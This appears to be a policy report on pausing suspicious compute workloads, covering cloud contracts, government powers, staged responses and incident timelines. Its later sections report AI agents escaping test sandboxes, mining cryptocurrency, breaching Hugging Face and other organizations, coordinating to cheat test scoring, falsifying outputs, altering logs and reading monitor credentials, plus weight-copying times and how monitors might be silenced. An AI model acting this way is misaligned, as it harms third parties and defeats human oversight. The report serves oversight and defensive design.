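A compute provider can usually stop a workload it finds suspicious, because its contract lets it suspend service before anyone has proved a violation. Public authorities have narrower powers. Most of these powers apply to companies or finished models, and none was written for a training run that a detector has flagged.

### What the contracts allow

The standard terms of three large providers differ mainly in how much warning customers get. AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose someone to liability. Google Cloud normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it can suspend immediately if it suspects outside access or needs to protect other customers. Microsoft promises to suspend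 only the "minimum necessary part" of a service, and to give notice first unless it reasonably believes it must suspend immediately.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of a suspension | All or part of the service | All or part of the service | The minimum necessary part |
| Risk to the customer's data | No promised retrieval period if AWS ends the contract for cause | Google marks a project for deletion after nine months | Microsoft may delete data if the problem remains after 60 days |
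| Limit on what the provider owes | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | Separate appeal process | None in the suspension clause |

According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down running workloads, and the owner receives an email explaining how to appeal. Google said in 2024 that it reviewed appeals within two business days. A customer wrongly suspended on a Friday evening could therefore be offline until Tuesday.

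The liability limits leave most of the cost of a mistake with the customer. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 chips for four weeks at $2 per chip-hour:

2,000 × $2 × 672 hours ≈ $2.7 million

The customer could normally recover no more than it paid in the past year, even if the suspension ruined a product launch worth much more. All three contracts exclude lost profits, and AWS can keep charging fees during a suspension.

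These clauses give a provider little basis for suspending a workload over an alarm for undeclared training. None of them mentions a customer's declared workload or a limit on FLOP, and training a model is an ordinary use of rented chips. AWS and Google can end a contract without cause on 30 days' notice, but a training run could finish in that time. A provider that wants to act on a classifier's alarms should therefore add contract terms that require customers to declare large workloads and allow the provider to pause any that don't match the declaration.

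AWS can also terminate a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". Because a request doesn't have to be a legal order, an official with no legal power to stop a workload could ask AWS to stop it, and if AWS agreed, no judge would have looked at the evidence.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

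Microsoft's reviewers used financial statements, internal documents and messages, without reading the unit's data. These records showed how much storage the Israeli defense ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. A provider's own records were therefore enough to support a suspension, and the same kinds of records would be available after a compute alert.

However, Microsoft hadn't acted on those records before the newspaper published its article. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft couldn't access without breaking its privacy commitments. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the completed investigation never examined the stored data either. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complains that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it suspended,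 so outsiders couldn't judge whether the suspension was too broad or too narrow.

The suspension also came late, taking effect 50 days after the article. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of publication. The collection held as much as 8,000 terabytes. A model with 400 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 0.8 terabytes, so a developer who learned of an investigation could remove it far more easily.

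### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on the refinery of Nayara Energy, an Indian company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut Nayara off from email and other services. According to S&P Global, Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of its fuel stations.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) says Nayara's employees couldn't reach company data they needed for daily operations. Nayara also cut its refinery's output, but the article attributes this to a lack of storage and ships.

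Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in the contract (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). According to Rediff (2025), part of the company that supplied Nayara's replacement email, the cutoff came on Monday, July 28, and service was restored at 10 a.m. that Wednesday. The restoration came shortly before the hearing, and Nayara withdrew its request for an order.

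The court never decided whether the suspension was lawful, so the case gives other providers little guidance. It does show how a provider can be caught between two legal systems. Microsoft was trying to comply with European sanctions, while the customer and its operations were in India, where those sanctions had no direct force.

### What governments can order

The speeds in this table are rough estimates:

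| Power | Who acts | What they must show | Likely speed | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency economic powers | The president, usually through the Treasury | A declared emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Same day once an emergency exists | Accounts and services, including running workloads |
| Proposed US identity rule | The Commerce Department | Reasonable grounds to connect a foreign customer or country with malicious cyber activity | Not in force | Foreign customers' accounts |
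| US botnet warrant | A federal judge | Probable cause | Hours to days | Software running on hijacked machines |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A breach, or a serious risk found by an evaluation | Weeks or longer | A model and its provider |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general, through a court | A violation of the law | Months or longer | The developer |
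| Texas's SB 6 | The grid operator and the utility | A grid emergency | Minutes to hours | Everything at the site |
| Proposed UK shutdown power | A government minister | An AI security or operational emergency | Not in force | A data center or AI system |

The US emergency powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the Treasury freeze property during an investigation, so it comes closest to a power to suspend a workload on suspicion. An order under the Act could forbid a US provider to serve a foreign customer, but it couldn't apply to an American company that secretly trains a model in the US with no foreign involvement.

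The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and would let the department restrict some of those customers' accounts. Providers would also have to report when foreign customers train certain large models. This reporting requirement was based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded.

Botnet warrants can authorize action against running software. Since 2016, a single US judge has been able to authorize remote searches of hijacked computers in five or more court districts. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers hijacked by Chinese state hackers. However, the legal basis for these warrants is a computer crime against the machines' owners, which a company does not commit by training an unreported model on its own chips.

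Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order stops sales but not necessarily training, especially if the chips are outside the EU.

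The two state laws rely on reports and penalties, and neither creates an emergency power to shut down a workload. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

Texas can cut a large site's electricity when the grid runs short of power, but not because a model is unlicensed. SB 6, passed in 2025, applies to sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and requires new ones to have equipment that lets the utility reduce their load during a shortage. Nobody has to show that the site did anything wrong. Workloads may also continue on backup generators.

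The UK has considered a broader power. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), a minister explains that the bill would bring data centers under existing cybersecurity rules. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026) covers a government power to direct the regulators who enforce those rules. That power would affect data centers only indirectly.

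ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* describes an amendment that would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Even if Parliament had adopted it, the government would still have had to write those regulations. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes a similar amendment in the House of Lords. Neither amendment was law, and an unreported training run would not automatically count as an emergency.

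The largest gap in the authority to suspend workloads concerns unreported training runs, which most detection research addresses. If a US developer trains a model on its own chips without making a required report, a state can seek a penalty, but no official has a clear power to pause the run while investigators check it. If the developer rents the chips, the provider can pause the run only if the contract gives it grounds. Pausing a run split among several countries would require a separate legal basis in each.

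### Stopping a workload in stages

A provider can often get the time it needs without shutting down an account. The table pairs each step with a reasonable amount of evidence for taking it:

| Step | When it is justified | What it interrupts or destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Any alarm worth reviewing | Nothing |
| Preserve evidence | The first review finds no innocent explanation | Little, but the saved copies may contain private data |
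| Limit network access | Two different kinds of evidence agree | Users' access to a service, and transfers to other sites |
| Throttle | The same, if waiting at full speed could cause harm | Speed; permitted services may become too slow to use |
| Pause the job | A violation is likely and delay would be harmful | Work since the last save, and the time the chips stand idle |
| Suspend the account | The evidence concerns the whole account | Everything the customer runs, including unrelated services |
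| Cut power | Immediate physical danger, or an order that permits it | Everything on the circuit, including other customers' work and evidence in memory |

US investigators can require many online service providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once, without a judge's approval. The request doesn't entitle them to read the records. Shutting down a machine erases whatever is only in its memory, so staff should save the evidence before they shut anything down.

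The right order depends on the workload. A training run exchanges little data with the internet, so blocking outside traffic hardly disrupts it, while still preventing the developer from moving the model elsewhere. The same block causes a complete outage for a service that answers users' questions.

Throttling works well on conventional training, where slowing a few chips slows the whole run. A provider that hosts only part of a run could also slow the rest if the parts run synchronously, but not if the developer uses a method that lets each site continue independently.

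A pause costs less if the customer can save its work first. If the last save was an hour ago, stopping 2,000 chips without warning wastes 2,000 chip-hours, or $4,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Keeping the chips idle for a day costs another $96,000.

Shared hardware can make a suspension dangerous. Suppose a hospital flags urgent brain scans with software that its supplier runs on chips rented through a reseller. If another of the reseller's customers sets off an alarm and the provider suspends the reseller's whole account, the hospital loses the software. Providers should know before an emergency which accounts support hospitals, emergency services or utilities. They can then isolate only the suspicious machines, or move the essential service before suspending the account.

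### From an alert to a 72-hour pause

In the earlier alert, a customer rents 2,000 chips for a declared inference service but appears to have been training for four weeks. Suppose a future law requires approval before any training run passes 10^25 FLOP, and the contract permits a pause if a customer breaks this rule.

The duty analyst confirms that the network traffic also looks like training, and saves the records. The customer has used about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and, at 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, would take another 117 days to reach the threshold, so there is no reason to stop the job. The analyst asks the customer for an explanation.

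The customer doesn't answer. The analyst then discovers that the same owner controls four similar rentals, which exchange data with the first. The combined total is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the combined speed is 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second:

(10^25 − 9.68 × 10^24) ÷ (4 × 10^18) ≈ 81,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

This assumes the chips run at 40% utilization. At 42%, the run has already passed the threshold, so the provider can't safely wait the full 22 hours.

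In the five clusters, the incident manager blocks internet traffic only from the machines that appear to be training, because one of the accounts belongs to the reseller that serves the hospital.

The head of compliance and a company lawyer, neither of whom worked on the alert, approve a pause of up to 72 hours. They give the customer an hour to save its work. With 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, a full 72-hour pause could waste $1.44 million of computing time.

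The regulator's duty officer receives the evidence and has those 72 hours to ask a judge to extend the pause. The job resumes if the judge refuses, if the officer does nothing, or as soon as the customer shows that it has approval. Nobody suspends the reseller's account or cuts the power, because either step would harm other people without making the training any harder to resume.

A provider could write its own steps in this process into contracts today, but the regulator and the judge would need a new law to carry out theirs.

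### How much proof a pause needs

The threshold used earlier for investigations, F ÷ (F + M), also applies to pauses if F is the cost of a mistaken pause and M is still the cost of a missed violation. Suppose F is $1.44 million:

| Cost of a missed violation | Chance needed to justify a pause |
|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 13% |
| $1 billion | 0.14% |

In the earlier example with a million jobs, only 0.03% of alarms were correct, which is too low to justify a pause in either row. A second, independent sensor would raise that share to about 1%. That would be enough for a regulator that valued a missed violation at $1 billion, even though 99 of every 100 pauses would stop a permitted job.

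This shows why a cost comparison shouldn't be the only test. F includes the idle chips but not the hospital, the customer's reputation or the value of a reliable cloud service. The larger the harm someone imagines from a missed violation, the weaker the evidence they would accept. A law could prevent this by requiring a minimum level of evidence, such as enough to show that a violation is more likely than not, before anyone pauses a job for more than a few hours.

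### Whether software should suspend jobs by itself

Stolen accounts are one argument for automatic suspension. In the Jet Night case, the thief ran up about $125,000 an hour, so even a short wait for a human decision was expensive. Some automatic steps are also easy to undo. If software blocks a key published online, an honest customer can create a new one.

The argument is weaker when the evidence comes from a workload classifier. If a provider automatically stopped every job its classifier flagged in the million-job example, it would stop about 30,600 permitted jobs to catch ten violations. A software update could also change many honest customers' readings at once, and automatic suspension would then cause a widespread outage. A person reviewing the alarms might notice that they all started together.

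Providers could reasonably automate steps that are narrow and quick to reverse, such as blocking a leaked key, enforcing a spending limit the customer chose or saving logs. Anything that stops a paying customer's job should need a person's approval, and staff should be available to give it at night and on weekends. The drawback is that a fast violation may finish before anyone decides whether to stop it.

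### Review after the fact

When a US government agency suspends someone on suspicion, the Constitution usually requires a prompt chance to respond. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer's license after a positive drug test on one of his horses. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a hearing because the test gave it a reasonable basis, but it found the suspension unconstitutional because the law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterward.

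A compute alarm is similar to that drug test, but a classifier with a precision of 0.03% is a much weaker basis for action. A fair hearing would show the customer the main evidence, including the type of signal and the detector's error rate. The regulator could withhold the classifier itself, and a court-appointed expert could check it in private.

Freezes without prompt review can last for years. In 2006, the Treasury used emergency powers to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated possible links to Hamas. A federal court ruled in 2009 that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by freezing the assets without probable cause or adequate notice. An automatic end date, like the 72 hours in the example, would force the government to present its case sooner.

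These constitutional rules don't normally apply to a provider that acts on its own. Lawfare argues that technology companies now hold "kill switches" over government surveillance programs, and that this power brings new responsibilities. A law could require providers to give reasons for each suspension, have a different person review it within a day, and publish how many suspensions they reversed.

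### Who pays for a mistake

Suspensions will sometimes cost honest customers money even if everyone follows the rules. When a government orders a pause for the public's benefit and finds no violation, it is fair for the public to pay for the idle computing time and any lost work. Compensation would also give officials a reason to be careful. But it might make them too careful, since an agency with a small budget could hesitate to pause a large and dangerous run. Paying compensation from a central fund would reduce that problem.

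When a provider suspends an authorized workload by mistake, refunding the fees for the suspended period is a sensible minimum. Full compensation for lost business would be fairer to the customer, but it could make providers unwilling to suspend a workload unless they are certain it is unauthorized.

Providers also want protection from lawsuits. The emergency-powers act already shields people who comply in good faith with its orders. The Bank Secrecy Act's protection is narrower and covers only banks' reports. If a new law protected every suspension, providers might cut off customers to avoid any risk of blame, just as banks file reports defensively.

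A better rule would protect a provider from liability only if it saved the evidence, had a person review the alarm, chose the least disruptive step that would work, and restored service promptly once the suspicion ended. A provider that suspended a whole account when it could have isolated one cluster would still be liable for the unnecessary damage.

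## Detecting and responding in time

The power to pause a workload is useful only if someone uses it before the harm is done. The delay between the start of unauthorized work and its end has five parts:

- sensing, until the instruments have recorded enough to raise an alarm;
- confirmation, while staff or software check a second kind of evidence;
- human review, while somebody notices the alarm and works out what it means;
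- decision, while a person with the authority to act chooses what to stop;
- execution, until the stop has taken effect on every machine.

The table gives a time budget for four kinds of response:

| Stage | Automatic limit | Staff on duty | Office hours | Formal investigation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensing | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 1 day | 30 days |
| Confirmation | 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 day | 14 days |
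| Human review | None | 30 minutes | 2 days | 30 days |
| Decision | Made beforehand | 15 minutes | 1 day | 14 days |
| Execution | 2 seconds | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Total | 15 seconds | 70 minutes | 5 days | 3 months |

The three-second figure is Kimpson's laboratory result on one chip, and the five-minute figure is the window the building-power detector uses. In 2026, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute limit on reviewing its most severe alerts. Banks usually have 30 days to file a report. The other figures are assumptions.

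A faster sensor makes a large difference only in the first column. With staff on duty, cutting the sensing time from five minutes to three seconds would shorten the response by 7%. Most of the delay in the 2026 incidents also came after the first signal.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

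The researchers first suspected a network misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the firewall violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the GPUs meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its task instructions included this.

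The case became widely known in March 2026 through press coverage such as Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. *Let It Flow* gives no dates for the alerts, so nobody outside the team can calculate the delay. The firewall detected the traffic automatically, but the violations recurred before the team confirmed the cause.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

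In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and the machines running it were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible.

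Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

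OpenAI had three earlier chances to intervene:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | Response | Days before July 11 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the board was | 46 |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue | 14 |
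| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared server | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, replaced it and resumed testing on July 7 | 6 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert was hard to judge because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. Staff who expect such activity can easily mistake a real escape for part of the test.

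The agents reached the internet again on July 8. At 16:07 UTC on July 11, they ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on July 13, about 46 hours after that first command, when Hugging Face's security team had already cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

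Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts the company's security alerts. But noze's summary of the company's later report says several tools had produced signals during the attack, and nobody had prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time.

When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it asked whether its data had been affected. On July 20, it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found while investigating a separate alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first command, when it learned that Hugging Face had already canceled the credentials because of the attack.

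### Five and a half hours on July 19

The alert that led OpenAI to the answer concerned an attack on its own network. The company's timeline for July 19 shows how much agents did while staff were responding (all times are UTC):

- 12:03: a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity.
- 14:43: agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.
- 15:59: agents gained full control of a server.
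- 17:37: staff began stopping the tests.

The response took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin, and stopping all the workloads took longer. OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of internal models were shut down by July 23, then found and stopped another one on July 29.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If these rules had applied to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the work by about 13:03, 100 minutes before agents read the secrets.

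OpenAI has also expanded a monitor that reads its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company believes this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgment in hindsight and gives no false-positive rate. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue.

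### Breaches found months later

On June 18, an AI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the entry. If OpenAI had reported it immediately upon discovery, the people responsible for the portal could have started checking for damage at least ten days earlier.

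Anthropic found its own cases by searching old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three tests in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems. The earliest breach was in April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

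Anthropic began its review on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all hacking tests that day. It had found all three incidents by July 24 and notified the organizations on July 27, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The State of AI adds that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and that the two organizations it could reach had not noticed the breaches.

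The search took about two days, but the evidence of the earliest breach had been in Anthropic's records for at least 12 weeks. A weekly search of the same kind could have cut that delay to under two weeks, though reviewers might have missed the breach until they learned from the OpenAI case what to look for.

| Incident | Start | What exposed it | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
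| ROME | Not published | A cloud firewall | Not published |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | At Hugging Face, security alerts sorted by AI; at OpenAI, an alert about another attack | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI's discovery in August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest breach | April | A search of test transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks |

### Why power readings didn't expose these agents

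OpenAI's report doesn't mention power readings or workload classification, and neither provided the first sign in the ROME or Anthropic cases. In the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, the chips running the agents were doing permitted inference, so their power use would look much the same whether an agent was solving its task or breaking into another company.

ROME is the case where a workload classifier would have had the best chance of detecting the unauthorized work. Cryptocurrency mining and AI training use a GPU differently, and Rahman and Tajdari's first classifier separates the two. It might have shown that some chips were mining instead of training, even if the agent had hidden its network traffic. If the agent had run another AI model instead, that work would have been harder to distinguish from the authorized training.

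### How long human intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives a median of 14 days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery in cases the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* gives an average of 29 minutes in 2025 for criminals to move from the first machine they enter to another, with the fastest taking 27 seconds.

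Both companies sell security services, and their figures come from cases they handled or observed. As with botnets, the figures leave out cases nobody found, so Mandiant's median is probably too short.

Hugging Face removed the agents much faster than the typical victim in Mandiant's data removes an intruder, but it still lost private data. A 70-minute response would also be too slow to stop the average criminal intruder in CrowdStrike's data from moving beyond the first machine.

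The agents weren't especially quick by that standard. According to noze's timeline, they had full control of a Hugging Face server by 19:53 on July 11, almost four hours after their first command. CrowdStrike measures something slightly different, but the timeline suggests that the agents' advantage came more from numbers and persistence than from the speed of each step. Hundreds of them worked in parallel through a weekend and shared what they learned.

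### Copying a model in 13 minutes

An AI, or a person who controls it, could do lasting harm by copying the model's weights to a computer outside the owner's control. Pausing the original wouldn't stop the copy. For a model of one terabyte and a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the time needed is

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The 15-second automatic limit would stop the transfer after about 19 gigabytes, or 2% of the model. Staff on duty need 70 minutes to respond, which is enough time to transfer the whole model five times. OpenAI's delay on July 19 was long enough for 25 copies.

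Limiting the connection is a cheaper way to gain time than speeding up the staff:

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---:|---:|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |

The limit on outgoing data has to cover all connections together, since an agent that used ten at once could copy the model out in a tenth of the time. A training cluster can accept a low limit, but a popular service that sends 10,000 4-kilobyte answers a second needs 320 megabits a second, which is enough to copy the model in seven hours. The service's owner could keep the weights on machines with no direct outside connection and let only the answers through.

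### How fast an AI could improve itself

Researchers disagree much more about how quickly an AI could make itself more capable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. An AI that improved its own design would become better at finding the next improvement, and it might need no new hardware.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano expects a more gradual change, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He argues that somewhat weaker systems will speed up research before any system can do all of it.

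Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends largely on a number, r: how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In a simple version of this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but research also goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

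2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 341 years | 171 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 13 months | 5 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 11 months | 2 days |

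Eth and Davidson think the evidence from past software progress is consistent with r being above 1. The main objection is that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If experiments can't speed up as fast as the thinking, every doubling takes longer than in the table.

Large training runs also take time. On a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 days. An AI that improved within hours would have to rely on smaller changes. It could do 10^24 FLOP of further training, which takes seven hours on 100,000 of these chips, or use better tools that need no training. A power monitor would be poor at detecting either change in a data center where training is permitted.

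The evidence from 2026 so far doesn't support the view that predicts the fastest progress. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, even though it uses its own models for much of the work. This finding is a self-assessment, and it is better as evidence about the past than as an early warning, because a doubling has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained.

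The OpenAI incident shows that a group of agents can get better at a task without any change to their weights. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer for any task in the test. But they were all working on one narrow problem, so the incident is weak evidence about how fast they could improve at AI research.

### Which alarms still help

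The next table combines these speeds with the time it takes to act on an alarm:

| Time from first sign to loss of control | Action within seconds | Action within days | Action within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Helps, if the limit is automatic | Too late | Too late |
| Months | Helps | Helps, especially early on | Probably too late |
| Years | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the violation continues |

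If an AI's self-improvement takes only hours, people can't meet in time to stop it, so the limit would have to be automatic. It would also have to react to the right sign, and nobody has tested a detector for an AI that is improving itself.

If it takes months, staff have time to investigate, but that time may shrink as the AI improves. With r at 2 in the example, the first doubling takes four months and the tenth takes five days. The five-day response from the time budget is fast enough at first, but by the tenth doubling it takes as long as the doubling itself. A developer would have to agree on a stopping point while it still had months to respond.

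If a model takes years to improve, even monthly billing records and formal inspections can affect the outcome. Seconds still matter for theft, because a slowly improving model can be copied as quickly as any other model of the same size.

### Limits set in advance

A pre-authorized limit saves time because people decide beforehand what will trigger it and what it will stop. The software can then act at once, and people review the decision afterward. The argument against letting a classifier stop customers' jobs automatically was the number of false alarms. False alarms matter less when a developer is running its own experiments, because it can stop them without anyone's permission and a mistaken stop does less harm.

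Suppose a wrongly paused experiment leaves 1,000 chips idle for an hour at $2 each, a loss of $2,000. If a missed escape would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real escape is above

2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 10,000,000) = 0.02%

By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped the test on June 27. But the calculation counts only one false alarm. With 30 false alarms a day, the idle chips would cost $60,000 a day, and researchers would start asking for exceptions.

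A developer can cap each job's chips, running time, spending and outgoing data, and require a person to approve any increase. These caps work even if no classifier or person has recognized the job as dangerous. They will sometimes stop a lawful job that needs more than they allow, although its owner can avoid this by requesting an increase early.

Another option is permission that expires. A job might run for ten minutes at a time and continue only if the monitor renews its permission. If the monitor fails or staff don't answer, the job stops. OpenAI is working on a similar system that would end tests if the people it alerts don't respond quickly. But a broken monitor then stops authorized jobs too, and anyone who can trigger false alarms can shut down other people's jobs.

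Preparation also shortens the human review. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and could work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It now recommends testing such a model before an incident.

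Investigating an incident can take much longer than stopping it. METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A 72-hour pause would end long before then. The developer could resume the work under tighter limits, or keep the model switched off until investigators know what went wrong.

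### When an AI can reach the monitor

Every stage of the time budget depends on a working alarm. On July 19, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline doesn't record any agent using them, but an intruder with such access might be able to silence a monitor or feed it false readings.

The agents tried to change records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false command outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all small-scale and mostly easy to notice. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents altered some logs they could reach, but the researchers saw no successful change to the original records behind the transcripts. Those records stayed reliable because the agents could not reach them.

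A monitor should run on separate machines, under accounts that the monitored system can't use, and write to logs that nobody can alter. If the monitor stops sending data, staff should treat that as an alarm. Staff can also run harmless test violations at unpredictable times and check that someone receives an alert for each one, which would expose a monitor that is still running but no longer reporting violations.

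A probe on the power cable is harder for an AI to reach, but its connection and the computer that receives its readings need the same protection. Operators can also use power readings to check logs. If the log shows an idle machine while the meter shows a heavy load, one of them is wrong.

A language model used as a monitor can read far more transcripts than people can, but the text it reads comes from the system under suspicion and may contain instructions meant to mislead it. Two copies of one model may also miss the same things. Stopping a workload should therefore not depend on a single AI monitor's judgment. The simplest backup is a limit on data or running time that applies whatever the monitor concludes, enforced by equipment that the AI has no account on.
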